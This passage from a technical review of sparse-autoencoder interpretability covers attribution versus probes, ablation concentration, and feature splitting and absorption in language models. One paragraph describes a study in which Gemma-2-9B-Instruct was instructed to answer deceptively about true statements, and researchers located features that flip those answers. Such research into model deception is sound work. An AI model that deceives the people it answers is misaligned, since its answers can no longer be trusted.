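To measure how far association can mislead, Guo and colleagues compared the attribution with the prediction of a simple probe. The probe fits a straight line to the model's output as a function of the activation along $\mathbf{d}_j$ at the prompt's final token. Multiplying the line's slope by the average edit gives a predicted change $P$. Their main theorem splits the probe's error exactly:

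$$P - A = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance} .$$

- The Stein residual is the difference between the slope of the line across prompts and the model's average local slope. Suppose a single activation $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often, and $F = x^3$. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient $3x^2$ is 3 at both of them, so the residual is −2 for an edit of one unit.
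- The omitted-variable term arises when activations that vary together in ordinary text do not move together under the edit. In the tense example, a probe on $x_2$ finds a slope of 2, because $x_1$ always rises with $x_2$. Steering along (0, 1) changes $x_2$ alone and has no effect, so the probe's error is 2.
- The edit-gradient covariance arises in ablation, where the edit is largest on the prompts where the feature is most active, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those same prompts. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, and $F = x^2/4$. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 1/2, which suggests a change of −1/2. But the only nonzero edit, −2, occurs where the gradient is 1, so the attribution is −1. Steering by a fixed amount has no such term.

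Token position is an important omitted variable. Ablation removes a feature wherever it fires in the prompt, but the probe uses only the final token. If the feature never fires there, the probe predicts no change, regardless of the ablation's actual effect.

### Predictions compared with real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They ranked features with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how important each feature's activations are for the output while allowing for dependence among features. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to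 0.403, though the edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example after the main analyses to illustrate the point, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals occur.

For very small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, as a correctly computed gradient must. For features chosen because their probe slopes were large, those slopes were too large by a median factor of about 130 to 400. Ablation is a harder test for gradients because it removes all of a feature's activation. The table shows how well each method predicted the effects of ablating single features.

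| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scores worse than a coin toss partly because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for every feature that does not fire on the final token. Among the 331 feature-task pairs where the probe's prediction and the attribution were both non-negligible, their signs agreed in 217, or about two-thirds. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided nearly all the zero predictions, but their signs still disagreed with the attribution for 16 to 54% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of average. The choice of token position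 therefore explains much of the probe's poor score, but not all of it. The gradient also did less well on the Gemma models, where it usually got the direction of the effect right but predicted its size only moderately well.

The comparison most relevant to practice is between rules for choosing features. Guo and colleagues used several rules to select sets of up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on prompts not used in the selection. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope. Depending on the model, ablating the attribution sets changed the answer's log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations on average, while ablating the probe-slope sets changed it by less than 0.03. The attribution sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by differences between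 class averages in 24 of 28 comparisons.

FDFI came much closer to the attribution sets. They beat it in 23 of 28 cases, but the average difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. FDFI uses only activations and outputs, so an observational method can find influential features, though nothing guarantees that it will. The comparison also scores features only by the strength of their effect, so a feature that disrupted every answer the model gives would score well. Testing selectivity would require measuring other outputs too.

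Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a related test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, though this was far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on the number ablated. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

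The probe list was weak partly because it ignored how active the features were. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activations into account, the selected features flipped 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. This fits the formula for ablation, in which a feature with a well-aligned decoder direction has no effect unless it fires.

### Features that match a concept but never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for silent features in a setting where the true directions are known. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations. One, limited to four active features, was well trained, and another, allowed thirteen, was deliberately degraded. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature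 whose decoder direction was closest to the concept's, ignoring the sign, and presented the concept alone 500 times to see whether the feature ever fired. Bal calls features that never fired "causally inert".

Bal later repeated the audit with newly trained SAEs and stricter control of randomness, counting only matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
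|---|---|---|
| Original audit: inert among all matches | 2 of 22 (9%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Re-audit: concepts with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Re-audit: inert among those matches | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The paper's abstract describes the 77% as features that pass the 0.90 threshold, but according to its results section, only one of the seventeen did. The others were weaker matches, so it is less surprising that they didn't fire. For matches that look good, the 17% from the re-audit is more relevant, though it is based on three features. Neither number is a stable property of the degraded setting. With the same limit of thirteen active features, only 11% of concepts had a good match in Bal's earlier three-seed comparison, compared with 82% in the re-audit.

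In the re-audit, all five inert matches involved pairs of concepts that the network had stored in opposite directions along one line, which causes little interference when the two rarely occur together. An SAE feature fires only for positive values, so a feature on that line fires for one concept and never for its opposite, even though its decoder direction fits both equally well apart from the sign. These are real cases of the silent feature, with the sign reversed. Ablating the feature had no effect on the opposite concept, but steering along the reversed decoder direction raised that concept's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other concepts' outputs.

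In a toy model, the experimenter knows every true direction and can present each concept alone, which makes it possible to establish that such cases exist and work out how they arise. Here, ablating a feature can have exactly zero effect even when its decoder direction matches the true one almost perfectly and the SAE is well trained. A toy model can't show how common this is in language models, where there are far more concepts, the concepts are correlated, and no list of true directions exists. Features in language models also fail to fire for other reasons, such as absorption by a more specific feature. Bal's audit also used only one training run per SAE and tested only the closest feature for each concept, so another feature with a slightly less exact direction might have fired as it should.

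In the toy results, closer matches still tended to have more selective ablation effects among features that fired. The correlation was 0.86 in the well-trained SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one.

Bal also tried the audit on a published GPT-2 SAE, using 83 hand-written concepts. He estimated each concept's direction from example prompts and lowered the match threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching feature above that threshold, and one of those seven features never fired. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of never-firing matches anywhere from below 1% to above 50%.

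### How far gradients close the gap

Researchers who have a model's weights can estimate effects from gradients instead of inferring them from activations. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, and multiplying it by each feature's edit gives attributions for all features at once. None of the analyses by Guo and colleagues took more than about two GPU-hours per model. Silent and unread features automatically get an ablation attribution of zero. The results on new prompts suggest that using gradients to choose which features to ablate avoids most of the problem with relying on activations.

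Steering effects are harder to predict from gradients because steering often uses large edits. Among the features FDFI had selected, Guo and colleagues checked how often the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest steering response per unit of edit. It did in all 28 combinations of model and task for a step of one standard deviation of the feature's normal variation, but in only 16, 10 and 5 of them at one, two and five times the feature's maximum activation. Random choice would be right in about 3. For strong steering, where gradients are least reliable, output scores offer another way to choose features by measuring their influence on the model's predictions.

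In the example with $F = x^2/4$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 1, so the attribution predicts that ablation will change $F$ by −2. Ablation actually lowers $F$ only from 1 to 0, because the slope flattens as $x$ falls to 0. Averaged over prompts, the attribution is −1 and the true effect is −1/2, which happens to be exactly what the probe predicts. Attribution is exact in the limit of small edits, but it can predict the effect of a full ablation less accurately than a simple correlation does.

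*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects for this by adding a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $F$. In the example, the term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-2)^2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which changes the prediction from −2 to the correct −1. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Researchers can also use its size relative to the original estimate to identify unreliable estimates and correct only those. In language models, most of the error came from the response of later layers, not from curvature at the edited component. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. These tests did not cover SAE features.

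Both methods estimate the effect of each edit separately. When two features change together, their interaction adds a term $\Delta_i^{\top}H\Delta_j$, and Zhang and Wang note that the number of these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Interactions matter most when several features carry the same concept, because each estimate can then be close to zero even if ablating the features together would change the answer.

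## Ablation: how many features carry an effect

Experimenters ablate features together to find out whether they share an effect. They rank the features, remove the top one, then the top two, the top five and so on, and record how much the model's behaviour changes at each step. The resulting concentration curve rises sharply at the first step if one feature carries the effect, and gradually if many features do.

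### Concentration curves and the effective number of features

Suppose ablating every feature for a concept lowers the right answer's logit by 4. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities.) The table shows the cumulative drop for four ways of dividing this effect among the features.

| Features ablated | One feature of 4 | Eight features of 0.5 | One of 2 and four of 0.5 | Eight redundant features |
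|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number | 1 | 8 | 3.2 | undefined |

The effective number of features condenses a curve into one figure. If ablating feature $j$ alone has the effect $e_j$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j e_j\big)^2}{\sum_j e_j^2} .$$

For a single feature this is $4^2/4^2 = 1$. For eight equal features it is $4^2/(8 \times 0.5^2) = 16/2 = 8$.

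The formula fails for redundant features. In the example, each of the eight features supplies one unit, but later layers need only four. Removing any one feature leaves seven units, so every single-feature effect is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The concentration curve stays flat until the fifth ablation. An experimenter who stopped after two ablations would conclude that the model does not use these features.

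Even without redundancy, the effective number can be misleading. One feature with an effect of 2 and 200 features with effects of 0.01 give an effective number of about 4, although no group of four features stands out. The problem is worse when effects have opposite signs. Two features with effects of 3 and −2 give an effective number of 0.08, so the formula makes sense only when all the effects have the same sign.

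A curve can also look flat because the ranking put the wrong features first. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a recurrent network for reasoning puzzles. Ablating the features with the largest activations harmed performance about as much as ablating the same number of random features. The paper concludes that the SAE does not localise the network's causal structure. But activation size does not measure how sensitive later layers are to a feature's decoder direction, so a ranking by measured effect might still have identified a few important features.

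*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports the effects of ablating single features in a model that forecasts time series. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse. In two of the three layers tested, the most harmful ablation did about 30 times as much damage as the median one, which suggests that the effect is strongly concentrated in a few features. In the final encoder layer, this ratio was 3.9 in a sweep of 64 features and only 1.03 in a sweep of 200. At least half of those 200 ablations therefore did nearly as much damage as the worst one, which would be surprising if each removed different information. Most of the damage may have come from something common to all the runs, such as replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

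### Small sets that carry whole tasks

Hoang and colleagues looked for features that support operations on the contents of a prompt. They worked with Gemma-2-2B after layer 12 and three SAEs of about 65,000 features each. The model had to do four tasks:

- In copying, a run of arbitrary words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- In word labelling, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model must label a new list that contains one of the sets.
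- In rule completion, the prompt contains invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model must apply one to a new name.
- In translation, examples establish the target language, and the model must translate a new word.

For each task, Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 examples in 1,000 families, each with its own template or mapping. They kept a feature if it was active at the final token on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the examples in at least 90% of families. This rule picks out features tied to the operation, because a feature for one particular word would be active in too few families. It selected between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the SAE.

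They then ablated all the features in each set together at the final token and restored the reconstruction error. The test used only examples that the untouched model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly. Each cell below gives the number of features, the accuracy after ablating them, and in brackets the average accuracy for the random sets.

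| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labelling | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the random sets in all twelve cases. Removing nine of the roughly 65,000 TopK features lowered word labelling from 100% to 18.4%, so the effect is highly concentrated relative to the whole dictionary. Hoang and colleagues removed each set all at once, so it is unclear whether one of the nine accounts for most of the drop. They note that their result does not show that every selected feature is necessary.

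Ablating features in the ReLU SAE did less damage, even though more features were ablated. On rule completion, ablating 78 ReLU features had a smaller effect than ablating 20 Matryoshka features. Shrinkage may be part of the reason, because it makes each ablation subtract too little, and the remainder stays in the reconstruction error that the experimenter adds back.

The feature sets for different tasks overlap. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features also belong to the word-labelling set. In the Matryoshka SAE, word labelling and translation share eight features. These shared features probably help the model look things up in the prompt generally, so ablating them to remove one skill would likely damage others.

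### Whether one feature has one effect

Ablating a feature always moves the activation along the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much the changes vary. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ablated it in each, and recorded the changes in the logits of all tokens. They scaled each list of changes to length one, which leaves a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ for context $i$, and averaged the similarity between all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

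$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_k .$$

A feature with $C$ of at least 0.8 counts as a "directed ray", meaning that ablating it has nearly the same effect everywhere. For other features, FEGA checks whether the effects point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. It estimates the number of dimensions by applying the effective-number formula to the strengths of the effects' perpendicular components instead of to features.

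Hoang and colleagues expected the number of features that carry an effect to depend on the features' role, which they describe with two terms from programming. A value-like feature represents fixed information. For example, a Paris feature represents the same city whether the prompt is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

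A pointer-like feature can be perfectly reliable even though its effects have no consistent direction. If ablating a copying feature always lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 4 and changes no other logit, then the changes in ten prompts with ten different words are mutually perpendicular. $C$ is then 0 and the effective number of dimensions is 10.

The pointer-like candidates were the features selected for the four in-context tasks. For value-like candidates, Hoang and colleagues used a task in which the model names the country a city is in. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest set of features that would let them swap the country without changing other facts about the city.

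| | In-context features, all three SAEs | Factual, ReLU | Factual, TopK | Factual, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Fewer than eight measurable effects | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Eligible for analysis | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| No shape supported | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
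| Opposite or clustered directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |

The 239 in-context features include some repeats, since a feature counts once for every task that selected it.

Factual features more often have effects confined to a few dimensions: 14 to 36% of the eligible ones do, compared with about 1% of the in-context features. But features with a single direction are rare in both groups, making up 0.2% of the eligible factual features (25 of 10,632) and 1.3% of the in-context features. A feature for a fixed piece of information is therefore no more likely to have the same effect in every context.

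FEGA leaves most features unclassified. It found no shape for 159 of the 239 in-context features. Of the 19,382 factual features, about three-quarters had either too few measurable effects or no supported shape. Unclassified features are not necessarily diffuse, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to these features.

The threshold for a directed ray is also strict. A feature with $C = 0.7$ fails the test, even though about 70% of the squared length of its scaled effects lies along their average direction. Such a feature might still be useful for steering, particularly if the user cares about only a few tokens in the vocabulary.

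The groups are less comparable than their labels suggest because the two selection rules differ so much. The ReLU set for city and country contains 12,900 features, nearly a fifth of the dictionary. It is unlikely that all of them represent countries, and many have hardly any measurable effect, which suggests that the procedure selected many irrelevant features.

### Features for a single word

Some features, at the other extreme, respond to just one word and its close variants, such as "follow" and "follows". These are about as disentangled as a feature can be. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether such features affect the model's output. For the ablations, they chose features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input vector than to any other's. They ablated each feature wherever it fired in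 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in the matching token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same SAE with similar activation strength.

Ablation lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, but the typical effect was tiny. On Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs published by Google, the median drop was 0.0024 logits, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. In five other combinations, the median drop was between 0.003 and 0.027 logits. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a substantial median drop, 0.37 logits, which lowers the odds by nearly a third. Many features therefore make a detectable contribution, but few are necessary for the model to produce the token.

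Ablating a minority of features causes most of the total drop in logits. Even in the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, where effects are smallest, the mean drop was 0.020 logits, several times the overall median. Effects also varied with the kind of word. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of those for function words, and 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

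The choice of output probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. A feature for "Paris" generally fires on the word "Paris", so the experiment measures the logit for "Paris" appearing again immediately afterwards, which a model rarely needs to predict. The same feature could matter a great deal for predicting "France" a few words later, but this experiment would miss that effect.

Cho and colleagues also found that ablating features for the same token can have very different effects in different SAEs. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the Gemma Scope feature for the fragment "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38, while ablating a feature from a BatchTopK SAE lowered it by 2.72. How much of an effect one feature carries therefore depends partly on the SAE.

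Cho and colleagues also read each layer's activation vector directly through the unembedding matrix, before and after an ablation, and compared the token's rank among all possible tokens. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of features with Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62 to 71% with Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models. They infer that Llama Scope features are redundant because others make up for a missing one. This explanation is less convincing, because ablating features in Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest median effect on the final output, the opposite of what we would expect if the features were redundant. A stable rank shows only that the rest of the vector still favours the token about as much as before.

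Ablating features jointly would be the proper test of redundancy, but Cho and colleagues ablated them one at a time. Their closest evidence comes from layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating a single-token feature lowered the token's logit by 1.91 on average. Ablating other features, chosen because their decoder directions were the next closest to the token, lowered it by 1.32. Several features in that layer seem to raise the same token's logit.

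The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer's depth, but the pattern differs between models. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of layers lowered the output logit at least 13 times as much as those in the first quarter, while early ablations disturbed the layers that followed more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the output was largest near the beginning of the network, with a mean drop of 1.83 logits at layer 1 and 0.11 at layer 30.

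### Moving an effect into the leading feature

If concentration depends partly on the SAE, it should be possible to train for it. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) obtained more concentrated effects with an adaptive graph SAE, which they designed for a different purpose. The method repeatedly identifies which features are special cases of others. For example, it placed a feature for mentions of an appellant under three broader features related to appeals and litigation. Training then shifts whatever a specific feature shares with its broader features back to them.

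Their ablation experiment used Gemma-2-2B at layer 13. For each of the 26 letters, they used a probe to find the feature that best predicted whether a word begins with that letter. They then ablated this feature on held-out words that begin with the letter and measured how far the letter's logit fell relative to the average of the other 25. The mean drop was 3.91 logits for the graph SAE and 3.23 for an ordinary one. Removing random directions or unrelated features of the same size changed the result by at most 0.14. Adding the feature on words that begin with another letter raised the target letter by 4.79 logits with the graph SAE and 4.22 with the ordinary one. For 21 letters, the graph SAE had the larger effect in both ablation and addition.

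Shen and colleagues then ablated the top two features together, then the top three, and so on up to five, each time dividing the total effect by the number of active features. The graph SAE's advantage was 21.0% for one feature, 5.1% for two and below 3% for three to five. If about as many features were active in both SAEs, the graph SAE's second feature must have added roughly half a logit less than the ordinary SAE's. The training seems mainly to have moved the effect into the top feature, without making the combined effect of the top few much larger.

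Extra training alone does not explain the change. Shen and colleagues took one partly trained SAE and continued training it in three ways, each for 40,000 steps. For each of 13 features chosen in advance, they recorded the smaller of its gains in ablation and addition. Graph training raised this figure by 0.87 logits on average, whereas two forms of ordinary training lowered it by 0.22 and 0.16. With 13 features, the estimate for graph training is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.51).

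The graph SAE's features were also easier to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 86%, compared with 80% for the ordinary SAE. Its features were clearer and its effects more concentrated, which is evidence against a trade-off between the two. The result may not generalise equally to all concepts. First letters are the standard test case for feature absorption, which the graph training is designed to reduce, so concepts with less absorption may benefit less.

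### Modules and circuits across layers

All the joint ablations so far removed features from one layer. A concept can also have features in many layers, with later features depending on what earlier ones add to the residual stream. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of every feature across layers on a behaviour, and kept those above a threshold. They then tested whether this circuit was enough for the behaviour by mean-ablating everything outside it. About 100 features preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half.

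Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features without estimating any effects. For a given prompt, such as one about the capital of China, they took the five most active features at each token in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a module.

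Usually only two or three modules per prompt had much effect when ablated. When the model was asked for China's capital, removing the China module changed its top answer from Beijing (97% probability) to Madrid, followed by Warsaw and Rome, so it was still naming capitals. Removing the capitals module instead shifted probability to words such as "the" and "China".

Deng and colleagues compared whole modules with the single feature whose ablation changed the output most. They ablated the module for the country or the type of fact in the prompt, amplified a different module, and counted how often the model's answer matched the amplified module.

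| What the experimenters changed | Whole module | Strongest single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that concepts are distributed across populations of features. Modules worked better than single features, but a single feature still succeeded in most cases. For these facts, this suggests that much of the effect lies in one feature and that using a group makes it more reliable. Success also depended on amplification, so the numbers don't measure how much of the original concept each ablation removed.

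Ablating a country-facts module left the model's accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verb tasks, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the verb modules was much less selective, reducing accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. The verb modules also steered poorly, with average success rates between 19 and 48%. Relations such as "synonym of" may not fit this method, because they don't favour a fixed set of output words. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads capture them better.

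### Why the counts differ

The experiments give very different answers to the question of how many features carry an effect.

| Source | Features | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 1 ablated | Score of one word | Median drop of 0.002 to 0.37 logits |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 ablated | First letter of a word | Mean drop of 3.91 logits |
| Hoang and colleagues | 9 ablated (TopK) | Labelling words by a rule in the prompt | Accuracy falls from 100% to 18.4% |
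| Deng and colleagues | Modules in several layers, ablated and amplified | Facts about countries | Intended answer in 90 to 96% of cases |
| Marks and colleagues | About 100 kept, the rest ablated | Subject-verb agreement | Most of the performance remains |

The counts differ partly because the experiments measure different things. Ablating a set of features shows how many must be removed to break a behaviour, and disrupting a single step may be enough. Keeping a set, the circuit, and ablating everything else shows how many features are needed to sustain the behaviour, which requires every step from recognising the subject to choosing the verb. The count for a circuit would therefore be larger even in the same model with the same SAEs.

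Accuracy and logits can also give different impressions of the same effect. Suppose that eight features each add 0.5 logits to the right answer, which leads its nearest rival by 3.2 logits. Removing six of them lowers the right answer's logit by 3, and the model still answers correctly. Removing a seventh brings the drop to 3.5, and the answer changes. Accuracy therefore makes the features look redundant until the seventh ablation, even though each contributes equally and independently to the logit. The large joint effects that Hoang and colleagues found are compatible with either independent contributions or redundancy.

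Some tasks involve more steps than others. Identifying a word's first letter involves one property with a fixed answer, so a single feature can plausibly carry most of the effect. Labelling a list by a rule in the prompt involves finding the rule, matching it and retrieving the label. The meaning of a feature count also depends on which layers the features come from. Ten features for China in ten successive layers may be ten stages of one signal, while ten in the same layer would mean that the SAE had divided the concept. Deng and colleagues' modules span several layers, so they cannot be compared directly with sets from a single layer.

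Selection rules probably have the largest influence on the number of features. With the same model, layer and TopK SAE, a rule based on how regularly features fire produced 5 to 22 features per task, while an optimised search for country features produced 2,828. The tasks differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Deng and colleagues excluded all frequently active features, and found in preliminary tests that ablating them made the model's output incoherent. Their modules would miss any part of an effect that these features carry.

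Some of the remaining variation comes from the SAE itself. Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of equal size on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B and found that the mean effect of ablating a single-token feature shrank from 0.152 logits with 25 active features to 0.036 with 100. In the same comparison for JumpReLU SAEs, the effect stayed near 0.04 logits as L0 rose from 14 to 95. A count of the features that carry an effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the SAE's sparsity and type.

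## Why one concept is spread over several features

SAE training can divide a concept among several features even if the language model represents it along a single direction. The model may also represent the concept in several places, or later layers may compensate for the loss of a feature. Any of these can make the effect of ablating one feature look weak, but they affect steering differently.

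### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrow features represent one broad concept, as with the three apostrophe features described earlier. In a small SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. No feature then represents punctuation in general, which may be the category the model uses.

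Suppose punctuation is split over three features, one for each of three marks. Ablating the comma feature may remove the whole punctuation signal at a comma, but it changes nothing at a question mark. If the three marks are equally common and ablating each mark's feature has the same effect at that mark, the average effect of ablating one feature over all punctuation is a third of the effect of ablating all three. Split features can therefore look weak on average even if each has a strong effect where it fires.

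In steering, the problem is instead that a single split feature also pushes towards one specific case of the concept. Suppose each of $m$ split features has the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i = (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ represents punctuation in general, $\mathbf{c}_i$ represents one particular mark, and $\mathbf{p}$ and all the $\mathbf{c}_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Steering with the comma feature then pushes equally towards punctuation and towards commas. Adding all $m$ decoder directions gives a general part of length $m/\sqrt{2}$ and a specific part of length $\sqrt{m}/\sqrt{2}$. The general part is $\sqrt{m}$ times as large, so steering with the whole group is closer to steering with the broad concept.

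In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used sparse probes for a word's first letter to detect splits. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for "l" and "L". Adding the second feature to the probe raised its F1 score by about 0.08, while each further feature added less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. Splits do little harm if the experimenter can recognise the separate features and edit them together.

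### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to spot because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks general. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a probe to find the direction for each letter. In an SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

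The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the letter feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction. For example, if the letter feature normally fires at 10 with a similarity of 0.6, it adds $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ units. The "short" feature, firing at 50, adds $50 \times 0.12 = 6$.

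Ablating the "short" feature lowered the logit for S by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, and no other feature had an effect above 0.5. Ablating the letter feature, which was inactive on this word, had no effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the letter probe direction from the "short" feature before ablating it, the large effect disappeared, so the model was relying on the feature's small component along that direction.

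They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ for "short", and make them perpendicular and of length one. The amount of absorption is $\delta$, from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
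| Word | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$, which is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of any other S word, the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} .$$

In the toy experiment, 25% of inputs contain the general concept and 5% also contain the specific one, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof allows the specific concept's feature to have a decoder vector longer than one, which most SAEs forbid. Rescaling that vector to length one raises the feature's activation to $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption and the penalty to about 0.271, which is still below 0.30.

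SAEs trained on such artificial data learned the absorbed pattern, including a BatchTopK SAE, which can use the feature freed by absorption to reduce error elsewhere. When the general concept varied in strength, absorption was often only partial. When the general and specific concepts were both at full strength, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1, so ablating it would remove only 22% of the general concept.

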